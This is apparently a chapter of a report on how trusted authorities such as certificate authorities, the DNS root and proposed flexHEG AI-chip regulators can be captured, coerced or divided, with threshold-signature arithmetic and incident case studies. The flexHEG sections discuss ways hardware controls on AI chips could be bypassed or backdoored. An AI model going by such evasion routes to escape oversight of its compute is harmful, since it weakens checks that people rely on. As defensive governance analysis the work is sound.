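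A log that insiders can't edit unnoticed makes it harder for them to hide what they did. Each entry includes a digest of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the link to the next one. An insider who controls the log could rebuild every later entry, so the company should send the newest digest to an outside auditor every hour. The insider could then rewrite only the entries added since the last digest was sent without being caught.

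An insider might instead keep a false approval out of the log. To prevent this, the payment service could refuse any approval without a signed receipt from the log's operator. The operator could still collude with the insider by signing a receipt for an entry and then hiding the entry. Even if the operator is honest, the log exposes a false approval only when somebody reads it.

### WoSign's secret purchase of StartCom

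Controls on employees depend on the company wanting its employees to follow the rules. A new owner may not want this, and outsiders may not know the company has a new owner.

StartCom was an Israeli certificate authority (CA) that browsers trusted. In September 2016 Mozilla reported, based on company registers in three places, that WoSign, a Chinese CA, had bought StartCom about ten months earlier. StartCom's 15 shareholders had sold all their shares to a new British company, which WoSign owned through a Hong Kong company. WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, was a director of every company in the chain and the sole director of StartCom.

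The sale was legal and the records were public, but Mozilla required CAs to report any change of control. WoSign and StartCom didn't report the sale and denied it when Mozilla asked. In February 2016 Wang described the British company as one of StartCom's shareholders, although it held all the shares. StartCom also threatened a former employee with legal action for trying to publicize the sale.

Whalley (2016), in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, reports that after WoSign bought StartCom, it replaced StartCom's staff, policies and issuing systems with its own. Browsers still held the same StartCom root keys, so their checks couldn't detect that WoSign was now in charge. Google and Mozilla's investigation concluded that WoSign had deliberately issued improper certificates to get around browser restrictions. Chrome stopped trusting certificates that either company issued after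 21 October 2016, and StartCom closed at the start of 2018.

The companies also kept separate votes in the CA/Browser Forum, whose rules allow one vote for each group of affiliated companies. Both voted on seven ballots after the sale. Their votes never decided a result, but they provided both endorsements for one proposal. A scheme that needs several parties to agree, such as one built on threshold signatures, gives no protection if the same person controls enough of them.

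The payments company could face this problem if a competitor bought its outside identity provider. Its contract should require notice of any change of ownership, and someone should check the company registers every few months. Notice is useful only if the company can change providers, so the company should also test that its payment service can switch to another issuer's key.

### Orders the authority can't refuse

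A government can compel an authority through legal orders without buying it. *Certified Lies* (Soghoian and Stamm, 2010) describes how an agency could use a court order to make a certificate authority (CA) issue a false certificate. The CA would follow its usual process but skip the identity check. The agency could then pose as a bank or an email service and read people's messages. It could also demand an intermediate certificate, which would let it make as many false certificates as it wanted without the CA's help or knowledge.

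At the time, Windows trusted 264 root certificate authorities (CAs), and every one of them could issue a certificate for any website. Users therefore depended indirectly on the government of every country where one of those CAs operated. Some governments ran their own CAs, but a false certificate from one of these would be proof of who had made it, so ordering a private company to issue one would be more discreet.

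Soghoian and Stamm had no direct evidence that any government had forced a certificate authority (CA) to issue false certificates. Their best clue was a company that sold governments a device for intercepting encrypted traffic with such certificates. This suggests its customers expected to obtain them, but they could have stolen them or used a CA of their own. The legal risk is better established, because courts had already made an email provider add a back door to its product and another company turn on the microphones in a suspect's car.

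Suppose a court orders the payments company's issuer to sign a token that lets an investigator read invoices as agent 4127, and forbids the staff from telling anyone. The two-person rule wouldn't help, because both people would obey the order. Public logs would expose many false website certificates, but a private issuer of agent tokens probably has no such log.

The company can still limit what an order can achieve. If the payment service accepts tokens only from a short list of keys, and changing that list requires the help of people at another company, a court can't create a second issuer just by ordering the first one to act. When an official asks staff to sign something, they should also wait until a lawyer has seen a written order, since someone claiming to be the police may be an impostor.

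A representative of one certificate authority told Soghoian and Stamm that it had a "kill switch" to erase the data at its data centre, so that it could move elsewhere if it received a court order. If an issuer of agent permissions did the same, it would prevent the misuse by causing an outage, and every agent would stop when its token expired.

### Certificates revoked under sanctions

In 2026, state policy led certificate authorities (CAs) to revoke thousands of Russian organizations' website certificates. GlobalSign, a CA with a large share of the Russian market, began its revocations on 13 June. Antipov (2026), in *HTTPS с геополитическим привкусом. Российским сайтам снова показывают красную карточку*, cites a Russian internet organization's finding that nine foreign CAs revoked 7,136 certificates belonging to 620 Russian organizations between 5 June and 15 September. GlobalSign accounted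 for two-thirds of the revocations. Almost 40% came on two days in June, which left little time to find replacements. By November, a Russian domain registrar put the total at about 11,000.

These organizations' certificates were revoked even though nobody had stolen their keys or shown that the certificates named the wrong owner, and accounts of the reason differ. *Sanctions force CAs to revoke TLS certs in Iran, Russia* (Cimpanu, 2026) traces the revocations to US Treasury sanctions issued in May. TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers* and Antipov point to new CA/Browser Forum rules on checking customers against sanctions lists. ServerNews' *Удостоверяющий центр GlobalSign начал отзыв EV-сертификатов у российских компаний, находящихся под санкциями* (2026) reports that GlobalSign, a Japanese-owned company registered in Belgium, was revoking the certificates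 of companies under EU sanctions.

More than one explanation may be right, since governments decide whom to sanction and the forum could have made CAs check more strictly. Sanctions on certificates were also not new. Let's Encrypt revised its customer agreement, but *Updating the Let’s Encrypt Subscriber Agreement to v1.8* explains that the revision only described existing practice. Let's Encrypt still serves non-governmental users in several sanctioned countries where the law allows it.

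Customers found it hard to avoid revocation by changing supplier. Some Russian organizations moved from GlobalSign to Harica, a Greek CA, which then revoked certificates too. TrustAsia, a Chinese CA that some Russian state bodies now use, had revoked 538 certificates by mid-September. Antipov also notes that the revocations have affected organizations that aren't on any sanctions list.

Cimpanu reports that all the major providers refused to serve Iran's state-run news agency in July, and that Iranian banks moved to Chinese providers in September to keep their websites online. Most organizations in both countries had only short outages because they quickly found replacements. The lasting problems affected the public. Seven large Russian banks now use certificates from a state-run CA that mainstream browsers don't trust, according to TechRadar, so their customers must install the state's root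 key or switch to a Russian browser. Security researchers have warned that the state could use that root key to intercept people's traffic, so by avoiding CAs subject to foreign sanctions, the banks may have exposed their customers to interception by their own government.

The Russian banks could easily find someone to sign new certificates, but had much more trouble getting their customers' browsers to accept them. The payments company would have the same difficulty if sanctions or a trade dispute cut off its identity provider. It could set up its own issuer and have its payment service trust the new key within a day, but it couldn't make its bank do the same, so it should agree on a substitute issuer with the bank in advance.

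### Pressure from the authority's own customers

Businesses that an authority oversees can also gain influence over it without bribing anyone. Symantec gave the Italian bank UniCredit an intermediate CA that could sign certificates for any name. According to Mozilla, UniCredit repeatedly issued certificates that broke industry rules. UniCredit also lacked the required audits, and Symantec knew this.

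In July 2016, Symantec received an assessment of UniCredit that fell short of the standard. It told the bank to stop issuing certificates, but left its intermediate certificate valid until 30 November to avoid disrupting the bank's business, "because our customers are our top priority". Symantec revoked the intermediate only after UniCredit broke the agreement by issuing another certificate in October.

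Symantec had a reason not to be strict, since a strict decision would have hurt a paying customer. Browser makers, who don't depend on CAs for their income, have been tougher. Soghoian and Stamm complained in 2010 that browser makers seemed unwilling to drop CAs that behaved badly, but browser makers have since dropped DigiNotar, WoSign and Symantec itself. An authority for AI agents should likewise give the power to revoke licences to people whose budget doesn't depend on the licence holder's fees.

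That may not be enough for a regulator of advanced AI, which might license only a handful of developers, all of them rich and better informed about their models than the regulator's staff. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third report on the flexHEG proposal, suggests that some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote on the rules for AI chips.

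### What a licensing power could do to a rival

A bank that loses its certificate can ask its customers to trust another certificate authority (CA), but the owner of a licensed AI chip can't switch to another regulator, because the chip accepts only the keys in its firmware. This restriction makes a licence effective against smugglers. It would also make a captured regulator much more powerful than a captured CA.

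Such a regulator could favour one company over another without refusing anyone a licence. Suppose the payments company applies for each new licence when it starts using the current one, which lasts 6.6 days. If the regulator takes ten days to reply, the company's chips sit idle for 3.4 days out of every ten. If a favoured competitor gets its licences in an hour, its chips never sit idle. The regulator could blame the difference on a backlog. The favouritism would be harder to hide if the regulator had to publish how long each applicant waited.

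A company might also capture a licensing scheme by buying the licences. In the talk *flexHEG*, David Dalrymple (Davidad), the researcher who came up with the original flexHEG idea, suggests that chips could require a tradable permit to run advanced agents, like the medallions that limit the number of taxis in some cities. With 50,000 permits worldwide, nobody could run an enormous population of agents. But a company that bought 25,001 of them would control most of the legal supply, even if the regulator were honest. Such a scheme would need a cap on how many permits one owner could hold.

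There is a serious argument for taking these risks. Petrie and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which a developer uses AI to speed up its own AI research and gains a massive lead. Rival states might take military action to stop one country from becoming so powerful. If large training runs needed several states' approval, no developer could lawfully gain such a lead without their consent. Licences could also reassure states that suspect each other of cheating. If a government says it has lost some chips, other states may fear it has moved them to a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie point out that refusing licences to those chips would help ease that fear.

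The same power can therefore prevent one party from dominating AI or help it do so, depending largely on who can refuse a licence, for what reasons, and whether anyone can overrule them. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that licensing by the government where a chip is used would give that government substantially more power over individual users, which it could abuse.

### Safeguards in the flexHEG proposal

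Aarne and Petrie would limit the scheme to real threats to international security and put its enforcement functions only on specialized AI chips, never on people's phones or personal computers. Countries could write these limits into their laws or constitutions. This might deter a government that respects its courts, but one set on abusing the scheme could ignore or repeal the limits.

Their other safeguards are technical. A change to the rules would need signatures from several states. For operating licences, they suggest requiring a signature from only one of a group of major states, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. That would protect a company against a hostile government if at least one other state was willing to sign. It would also weaken control over a dangerous developer, who would need only one friendly state, and a thief could steal any one of several keys.

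Agreement among states doesn't guarantee fairness. If a large majority of votes could change the rules, the majority might slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country, perhaps to force that country to share its technology. A veto for each major state would prevent this, but FlexHEG rules expire unless the states sign new ones, so a single state could threaten to let everyone's chips stop. The threat would be worse if that state had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller group extend the existing rules during a dispute. But if that group were too small, it might secretly extend the old rules for its own data centres after everyone else had moved to stricter ones.

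States would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie consider having rival blocs of countries build the protective enclosures for each other's chips, because each bloc would want to make an enclosure that the other couldn't open. They advise against doing the same with the guarantee processor, which checks the licences. The bloc that built it could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to restrict its rival's chips.

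### No secret lever

Davidad would allow an authority to stop computations only under policies it has disclosed. He argues that there should be no "secret lever" for shutting down someone's AI system. He would also bar the authority from using the hardware to spy on its owner, even through later updates.

This would prevent an official from secretly ordering a shutdown, but it would not prevent an unfair public policy. Davidad also accepts that policies might include some confidential data, such as the tests for dangerous hacking skills. An authority could abuse this by writing a secret test that only one company's model would fail, so independent reviewers would need to see the confidential part.

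Withholding a licence is a harder case, because the chip stops whether the regulator has refused or its server has broken. The regulator could publish a signed decision, with reasons, on every application by a set deadline. If the deadline passed and the chip's owner had neither a licence nor a published refusal, a court would have clear grounds to step in. The owner would also need a reserve licence to keep the chip running until the hearing was over.

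One way to stop an authority from singling out owners is to keep it from knowing which chip it is answering. Aarne and Petrie say that chips could be made to run only near approved servers, so that the servers' operator could choose where chips may run but could not discriminate between them. The first flexHEG report warned that such an operator could shut down a particular chip by ignoring its requests, which seems right if the chip identifies itself when it contacts the server. Davidad mentions satellites that send the same signed signal to everyone. A chip could use this signal to check its location without sending anything back, so the operator would have no request to ignore. The operator could still turn the signal off for everyone, but that would be hard to hide.

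### Whether today's rules can bind future ones

An authority may begin with fair rules and change them after everyone depends on it. Davidad wants policies that can be updated as often as every ten minutes, for use in an AI emergency. A group that took control of the update process could use that speed to shut down a competitor before any court could hear the case. He therefore also wants some updates to permanently rule out certain future policies, so that an authority can make promises it can't break.

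Aarne and Petrie would like rules about future rules, which they consider technically hard to build and hard to put into words, but they doubt that this approach will work in general. A precise test for whether a rule unfairly disadvantages a particular state would be very difficult to write. For example, a program that checks for country names would let through a rule that slows down one type of chip.

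They think one simple version is more feasible. If owners could decline updates, they would install only those that gave them more freedom, so in practice the rules could only become looser. That would protect owners from a captured authority. But the authority could never add a restriction after discovering a new danger, or force owners to fix a security flaw that let them evade the original rules.

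Binding rules may work better as limits on how the authority makes changes, since a chip can check dates and signatures far more easily than fairness. For example, the chip could refuse any new rule until seven days after its publication. An emergency rule could take effect at once but lapse after three days unless a larger group of states signed it. A captured authority could still do damage for three days, and a rule needed in a real emergency might lapse before the larger group agreed to sign it.

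### Checking without a switch

States could avoid creating the switch at all. Under a verification-only agreement, chips would produce trustworthy reports of how their owners had used them, but wouldn't stop anyone from breaking the rules. Owners would know what each report contained and could refuse to provide it. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give states no new coercive power.

Such an agreement relies on states to keep it, and Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to examine whether they would. In the model, two blocs of countries can keep to an agreement or race for dominance. Suppose a bloc values winning the race at 1.5 times as much as the agreement, has a 75% chance of winning if it breaks the agreement first, and faces a 10% chance that the race ends in catastrophe. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about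 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping it, so the two choices are almost equal. If the bloc considers catastrophe worse than losing, as it surely should, keeping the agreement is better.

The result is sensitive to these guesses. A bloc that valued winning three times as much as the agreement would be much more tempted to cheat. But Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably be more stable than rules built into the chips. With verification, one side could respond immediately if the other cheated, whereas built-in rules might hold back the honest side while the cheater pulled ahead.

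Verification alone would be a poor defence against a developer who didn't care about getting caught, or who could do irreparable harm within hours. To stop such a developer, a regulator may still want the power to withhold a licence. If only very large training runs needed a licence, a captured regulator could delay a rival's next model but couldn't switch off the agents that the rival's customers already use.

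## Dividing the authority among several parties

Whoever controls a regulator's power to withhold licences can stop any developer, not just a dangerous one. Sharing that power among several parties can limit its abuse without removing it. How well this works depends on how many of the parties have to agree and how much they have in common.

### Any one, all five, or three of five

Suppose the payments company replaces the authority that approves its large payments with five issuers, each with its own key. It could accept an approval from any one issuer, or require signatures from any three or all five. Assume that thieves have a 2% chance of obtaining each key within a year, that each issuer is unavailable 1% of the time, and that all these events are independent.

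When k of n issuers must sign, a thief needs at least k keys. If p is the chance of losing any one key, the chance that thieves can forge an approval is

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i issuers out of n. Approvals stop when fewer than k issuers are available, which means that at least n − k + 1 are down. If u is the chance that any one is down, the chance of an outage is

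Σ C(n, i) × u^i × (1 − u)^(n − i), summed from i = n − k + 1 to i = n

Suppose an action requires three of five keys, and each key independently has a 2% chance of being stolen. There are ten ways to pick three keys, so the chance that thieves hold exactly three is 10 × 0.02^3 × 0.98^2, or about 0.0077%. The chance that they hold four or five adds almost nothing.

| Who must sign | Chance in a year that thieves can forge approvals | Time without approvals |
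|---|---|---|
| A single issuer | 2% | 1%, or 88 hours a year |
| Any one of five | 9.6% | About 3 thousandths of a second a year |
| All five | About 3 in a billion | 4.9%, or 18 days a year |
| Any three of five | 0.008% | 0.001%, or 5 minutes a year |

Letting any one of five issuers sign almost eliminates outages but makes forgery nearly five times as likely as with a single issuer. Requiring all five to sign almost eliminates forgery but makes outages nearly five times as likely. Requiring three of the five carries about 260 times less risk of forgery and 1,000 times less downtime than a single issuer.

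These figures assume that thieves start over each year. If the issuers kept the same keys for five years, thieves could collect them one at a time. Each key would then have a 9.6% chance of having leaked, and the chance that thieves held at least three would be about 0.76%. If the issuers replaced all five keys every year, the five-year risk would be about 0.04%.

### Making one signature from several keys

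The simplest way to require three issuers is to give the payment service all five public keys and have it count valid signatures. With a threshold signature, the service instead holds one public key and checks one signature, which any three issuers can make together but two can't.

Dividing the authority starts with secret sharing, which splits a private key into pieces called shares. Suppose the private key is 7. The person splitting it picks a curve that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 2x + 3x². The five issuers receive the curve's values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three issuers could work out its value at x = 0, which is the key. For the first three issuers, the calculation is 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 1 × 40 = 7. Two points are not enough, because every possible key has a curve that passes through both. Real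 systems use remainders after division by a very large prime number, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

If the issuers rebuilt the key in one place each time they signed, a thief there could copy it. Joint signing avoids this. It works with signatures like the Ed25519 ones that Sigstore accepted, because their formula only adds and multiplies. An ordinary signer picks a secret random number r and computes

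S = r + h × (private key)

where h is the digest that covers the message. Suppose the first three issuers pick random numbers 5, 8 and 2, which add up to 15, and h is 4. Each multiplies its share by h and by its multiplier from the calculation above (3, −3 or 1), then adds its random number:

- Issuer 1: 5 + 4 × 3 × 12 = 149
- Issuer 2: 8 + 4 × (−3) × 23 = −268
- Issuer 3: 2 + 4 × 1 × 40 = 162

The pieces add up to 43, the same result a single signer with the whole key and the random number 15 would have got (15 + 4 × 7 = 43). The payment service therefore checks it like any other signature, although nobody put the key back together.

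FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020, works this way in two rounds. The issuers first exchange public values derived from their random numbers, then send their pieces. In simpler versions, a dishonest issuer that took part in many signings at once could combine the pieces into a forgery. FROST prevents this by having each issuer combine two random numbers in a way that depends on the message and everyone's public values. If an issuer sends a wrong piece, the others can identify that issuer, but they have to start again with a replacement.

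Whoever splits a key sees all of it, at least briefly. The issuers can avoid relying on such a person by generating the key together. Each issuer chooses a secret curve and gives every other issuer one value from it, then adds the values it receives to its own to get its share of the key. The private key is the sum of all the curves' values at zero, which no issuer learns. The issuers can also replace their shares regularly without changing the public key, so that shares stolen before a change can't be combined with shares stolen after it.

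A threshold signature looks the same whichever three issuers made it, so if they approve a fraudulent payment, an investigator can't tell from the signature who took part. If the five issuers had separate keys, their signatures would identify them. A company that chooses threshold signatures should therefore have each issuer keep its own record of what it signed. This drawback is easier to justify for chips with little secure memory, because they would need to store only one public key instead of five.

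### When the signers share a weakness

The 0.008% figure depends heavily on the keys being stolen independently of each other. Suppose a tenth of each key's 2% risk comes from a cause that would expose all five keys at once, such as a flaw in an HSM that every issuer uses. Thieves then have a 0.2% chance of getting all five keys that way, plus a small chance of collecting three separately, for a total of about 0.21%. Requiring three of five keys is then only about 10 times safer than relying on a single issuer, compared with 260 times if the risks are independent.

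Requiring all five signatures would hardly help, because the shared cause alone gives thieves a 0.2% chance of success. Adding two issuers and requiring four of seven signatures would also leave the risk at about 0.2%. If a tenth of each issuer's risk is common to all of them, no number of signers can make the scheme more than ten times safer than a single issuer. Buying one of the existing five a different make of HSM would be a better use of money than adding a sixth issuer.

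Outages follow the same pattern. If a tenth of each issuer's downtime came from a cloud provider that all five used, three-of-five approvals would be unavailable for almost nine hours a year instead of five minutes.

A designer can look for shared causes of failure by listing each issuer's HSM maker, software, cloud provider, country and owner. In a three-of-five scheme, the failure or compromise of anything that three issuers share can defeat the scheme, so no supplier should serve more than two issuers.

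The list should also include whatever each issuer relies on to judge a request. Suppose all five issuers approve the $18,500 invoice because the same automated reviewer marked it as genuine. An attacker who fools that reviewer gets five valid signatures without obtaining any of the issuers' keys. The issuers would be more independent if one checked the supplier's bank account, another phoned the supplier, and a third compared the invoice with the original order. But the company would then have to decide whether any three checks were enough, because a forged invoice might pass three and fail only the one that could reveal the forgery.

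### Why more certificate authorities can mean less security

The web's certificate authorities (CAs) resemble an arrangement in which any one party can grant authorization alone, because a browser needs only one valid certificate and almost any CA can issue it. Google couldn't have protected Gmail users from DigiNotar's false certificate by choosing a better CA for itself.

The risk of a serious breach grows with the number of certificate authorities (CAs). If each of the 264 root CAs that Windows trusted in 2010 had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious breach each year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 23%. The real risks are neither equal nor independent, but every added CA with the same powers gives an attacker another target.

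Website owners do benefit from having many CAs. If one stops issuing certificates, they can buy them from another, as many Russian organizations did after GlobalSign revoked theirs. But the Dutch government took weeks to replace DigiNotar's certificates, even though many other CAs were working normally. The any-one arrangement has near-zero downtime only if customers can switch at once.

The payments company could keep five issuers and limit the damage by giving each its own 2,000 agents, provided the payment service enforces the split. Websites have a weaker version of this protection. A website's owner can publish a list of the CAs allowed to issue its certificates, but the CAs are the ones supposed to check that list, so an intruder who controls a CA can ignore it.

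### The key to the internet's address directory

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Its top level, the root zone, lists where to find .com, .org and the rest. One master key signs the working keys that sign the root zone, and DNS servers around the world hold the matching public key. A thief who had the master key could make false entries for any name look genuine to servers that check signatures.

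In 2008 the US government considered dividing this key among several organizations. Under one option, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, each would have held a fragment. Today the single operator is Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which runs the DNS root and other internet registries under the name IANA, on contract to ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names. Outsiders take part as officers, and the rules require their presence.

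IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate a hardware security module (HSM) that holds the master key. The officers must come from separate organizations with no ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Three of them must insert their smartcards into the HSM one after another, and three must stay while it is active.

This differs from a threshold signature because each HSM contains the whole key, so someone who extracted the key from one HSM could sign without any officers. The cards stay in safe deposit boxes inside PTI's buildings, and the officers hold only the keys to the boxes. All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which adds no protection because it is printed in the public policy.

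IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) explains how PTI can proceed without the officers. If they can't attend and the signatures are about to expire, PTI may drill open the boxes. If it can't reach its buildings, it may create a temporary master key elsewhere and publish it. In either case, staff must film what they do. The officers therefore protect well against a rogue employee and make secret misuse difficult, but they can't stop an operator willing to break open the boxes in its own building.

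PTI does use secret sharing for its backups. It encrypts them with another key, which it divides among seven outsiders so that any five can restore it. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share, because losing three shares would make recovery impossible, and without the check PTI might not notice the loss until it needed the backup.

### A safe that wouldn't open, and then a pandemic

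IANA usually holds four signing ceremonies a year (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremonies*). One was due on 12 February 2020 in El Segundo, California, but the day before, staff doing routine maintenance found a fault that prevented them from opening one of the safes (Davies, 2020, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*). Having more officers there would not have helped, because they all depended on the same lock.

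IANA said in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) that the key was in no danger and that the ceremony could move to Culpeper, Virginia, which had a complete replica of the site. The move proved unnecessary. Work on the safe began on Friday morning, and by Saturday the staff had opened it and were fitting a new lock (Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*). The ceremony started 76 hours late and signed the working keys for April to June, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020).

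Internet users noticed nothing, because those keys weren't needed for another six weeks. That spare time protected the service at least as well as dividing the authority did. An issuer that signs one-hour tokens would have no such margin, so a safe that stayed shut for three days would have stopped every agent.

The pandemic then kept the officers at home. For the April ceremony, four of them sent their box keys to ICANN and PTI staff, who acted on their behalf, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). Using the master key required only three box keys, so the operator's own side held enough of them for that ceremony. The Register (2020) reported that the staff produced signatures to cover nine months instead of three, because nobody knew when a normal ceremony would be possible.

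Signing ahead works like a regulator's reserve licences, and the stored signatures need similar protection. IANA's rules normally forbid signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. In an emergency, PTI may create signatures with later expiry dates, but it must keep them in secure storage until they are within 180 days of expiring.

The officers' independence also doesn't extend to the equipment. ICANN had planned to replace the master key every three years, but after the 2018 replacement, the pandemic delayed the next one. PTI generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because the HSMs were reaching the end of their life, according to a talk by ICANN's Roy Arends at nog.fi, a network operators' meeting. A key generated in 2024 took over on 11 October 2026, eight years after the previous change.

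ICANN reported that the switch to the new key went as planned, although it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). The old key is due to be revoked in January 2027. Directory servers had 21 months to learn the new key before it came into use. If the old key were stolen, there would not be that much time to replace it, and dividing control of it would not speed up the change.

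### Licences signed by several regulators

For AI chips, Petrie suggests that several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, could sign each licence. The safety of a two-thirds rule also depends on the number of regulators. With three, a thief would need two keys and, on the same 2% assumption, would have about a 0.12% chance of getting them within a year. With six, the thief would need four keys, and the chance would fall to about 2 in a million.

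Anyone who divides the licensing key should also divide the manufacturer's firmware key, because a thief with the firmware key could still bypass the licence check.

For flexHEG chips, Aarne and Petrie vary the number of states required by the kind of decision. New rules need all the approving states, extending existing rules needs perhaps a majority, and licensing a chip needs any one major state. With five states, thieves would have a 9.6% chance each year of gaining the ability to forge licences, but only about a 3 in a billion chance of gaining the ability to rewrite the rules.

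Political disagreement is likely to cause more trouble than broken servers. Suppose new rules are due every three months and each of five states has a 10% chance of refusing to sign. If all five must agree, the signing fails 41% of the time. If three are enough to extend the old rules, the extension fails less than 1% of the time. But Aarne and Petrie point out that with only three states or blocs, any two form a majority and could threaten to let the rules lapse unless the third met their demands.

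Aarne and Petrie also consider giving states different numbers of votes. A major state would want enough votes to block a change by itself, which they put at n − k, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to pass a change. It needs one more than that. If seven of ten votes can pass a change, a state with three votes can't block it, because the other seven are enough, so it needs four. An error of one vote would deprive the state of its veto, so negotiators should check the count before they write it into chips.

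Adding more approvers also creates a political problem. Under a rule of unanimity, the state least worried about a danger can block a restriction, and a larger group is more likely to include a state that would. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as a single approver, which would give them a say without adding dozens of vetoes.

Each state could keep its signing key in a flexHEG device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions, so that no state could secretly extend the old rules for itself. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. The other states would have to be sure that no copy of the key existed outside the device.

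Two rival blocs could divide control of the hardware itself. Each would build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then achieve little without a matching one in the other. As in other all-must-agree arrangements, a fault in either processor would stop the chip. The mechanism that compares the outputs would remain a single point of failure, which Aarne and Petrie propose protecting with nested enclosures built by different blocs.

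### Identity without an issuer

Some designs have no issuer. In NostrAgent, by Larsen and Moghaddam, an agent's operator creates the agent's key pair and publishes a signed description of the agent on several relays, which are servers that store and pass on messages. A relay can withhold a message but can't forge one. The operator then signs a permission for the agent, and the agent can pass a narrower permission to another agent. A service checks the whole chain of signatures itself, which took 0.06 milliseconds for a chain of four. No authority has to be online, and none can refuse to register someone.

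NostrAgent also defends well against key theft. Each agent's description includes a digest of its next public key, and a thief who steals only the current key can't replace it without the next one. But if a thief gets both keys, neither the operator nor anyone else can recover the identity.

Relays don't copy messages to one another, so a service may still accept a revoked permission if it asks a relay that didn't receive the revocation or relies on a stored copy. Revocation is therefore less reliable than it appeared in a laboratory test with three relays, where a revocation typically appeared on all of them within 0.34 seconds. A stolen key also keeps working for an hour by default after an operator replaces it. During that hour, the thief could publish conflicting messages on separate relays, and no one could detect it. Larsen and Moghaddam say that detection would need a group of witnesses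 who agree on what each agent has published, which would bring back a kind of divided authority.

Replacing a key also creates extra work, because permissions signed with the old key stop working and must be issued again. An agent that had delegated work to 50 others would have to sign 50 new permissions. The paper reports this, but only after presenting replacement as a way to keep an agent's permissions intact.

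Accountability suffers most when the operator is the criminal. Only the operator can revoke an agent's identity, so a victim can't ask an issuer to revoke it. A service can block the agent's key, but the operator can create another immediately. NostrAgent tries to make fake identities expensive by charging for each one and letting agents vouch for those they trust. The charge in the tests was 1,000 satoshis, or $1 if a bitcoin is worth $100,000. Five fake identities, costing $5 in total, were enough to raise a trust score to 0.48 out of 1. A company would need better evidence before letting an agent move $18,500.

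The payments company's bank would therefore still keep a list of operators it would deal with, and whoever controlled that list would in effect be an authority. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that their design is a poor fit for regulated settlement. It better suits their own example, in which a forecasting agent buys weather data one query at a time and wrongly accepting a permission does very little harm.

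## Detecting wrongful permissions and recovering

Dividing an authority makes false permissions rarer, but any it still issues carry valid signatures, so verifiers will accept them. To find them, someone has to compare what the authority signed with what it should have signed. Website owners can do this because certificate authorities (CAs) publish the certificates they issue, and companies that run AI agents could use the same method. After finding a false permission, a company has to cut off the attacker without leaving its own agents idle for long.

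### How Certificate Transparency works

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that record website certificates. Google engineers began work on it in 2011, after the DigiNotar breach. Before a certificate authority (CA) issues a certificate for, say, shop.example, it sends a draft, which browsers would reject, to at least two logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate, typically within 24 hours. The CA copies the timestamps into the finished certificate, and the major browsers reject certificates that lack them.

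The logs are append-only, so an operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones unnoticed. The log's software computes a digest of each certificate, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until a single digest, the root, covers everything. The operator signs the root. To prove that certificate 3 is among eight in the log, the operator supplies three digests: those for certificate 4, the pair 1 and 2, and the group 5 to 8. Anyone can combine this proof of inclusion with certificate 3 and check that the result matches the root. Doubling the size of the log adds one digest to the proof, so a proof for a log of 80 million certificates needs 27 digests.

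A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries. A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and show a false certificate only to its victim, but people who watch the log can catch this by comparing the roots they have received.

Monitors are programs that read every new log entry and notify a domain's owner about certificates for that domain. If the owner of shop.example didn't order one, the owner can ask the CA to revoke it. The logs can't prevent the CA from issuing a false certificate, and browsers will accept one that has valid timestamps until somebody notices it and acts.

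### Twelve certificates that Cloudflare missed

Cloudflare runs a public DNS service at 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said that its staff had entered the wrong address during a test and that it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare couldn't verify this but found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

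Few companies were better placed to notice than Cloudflare, which operates public logs and runs a monitor that alerts its customers to false certificates. But the monitor didn't send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. Cloudflare also had so many certificates of its own that its staff couldn't review every alert, so it hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains.

Outsiders found the certificates instead. Someone posted about them on a technology forum on 1 September 2025, and Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports sent through its bug-reporting programme. The company began to investigate on 3 September, after Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, told a public mailing list that three of the certificates were still valid. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it, and Fina had revoked them all by the next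 morning. The response took less than a day once the right people knew, which was 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate.

Cloudflare called the detection lucky. Most DNS software doesn't require certificates to be in the logs, so Fina could have left its certificates out. Cloudflare has since stopped emailing customers about certificates it issued for them, so that the remaining alerts are worth reading.

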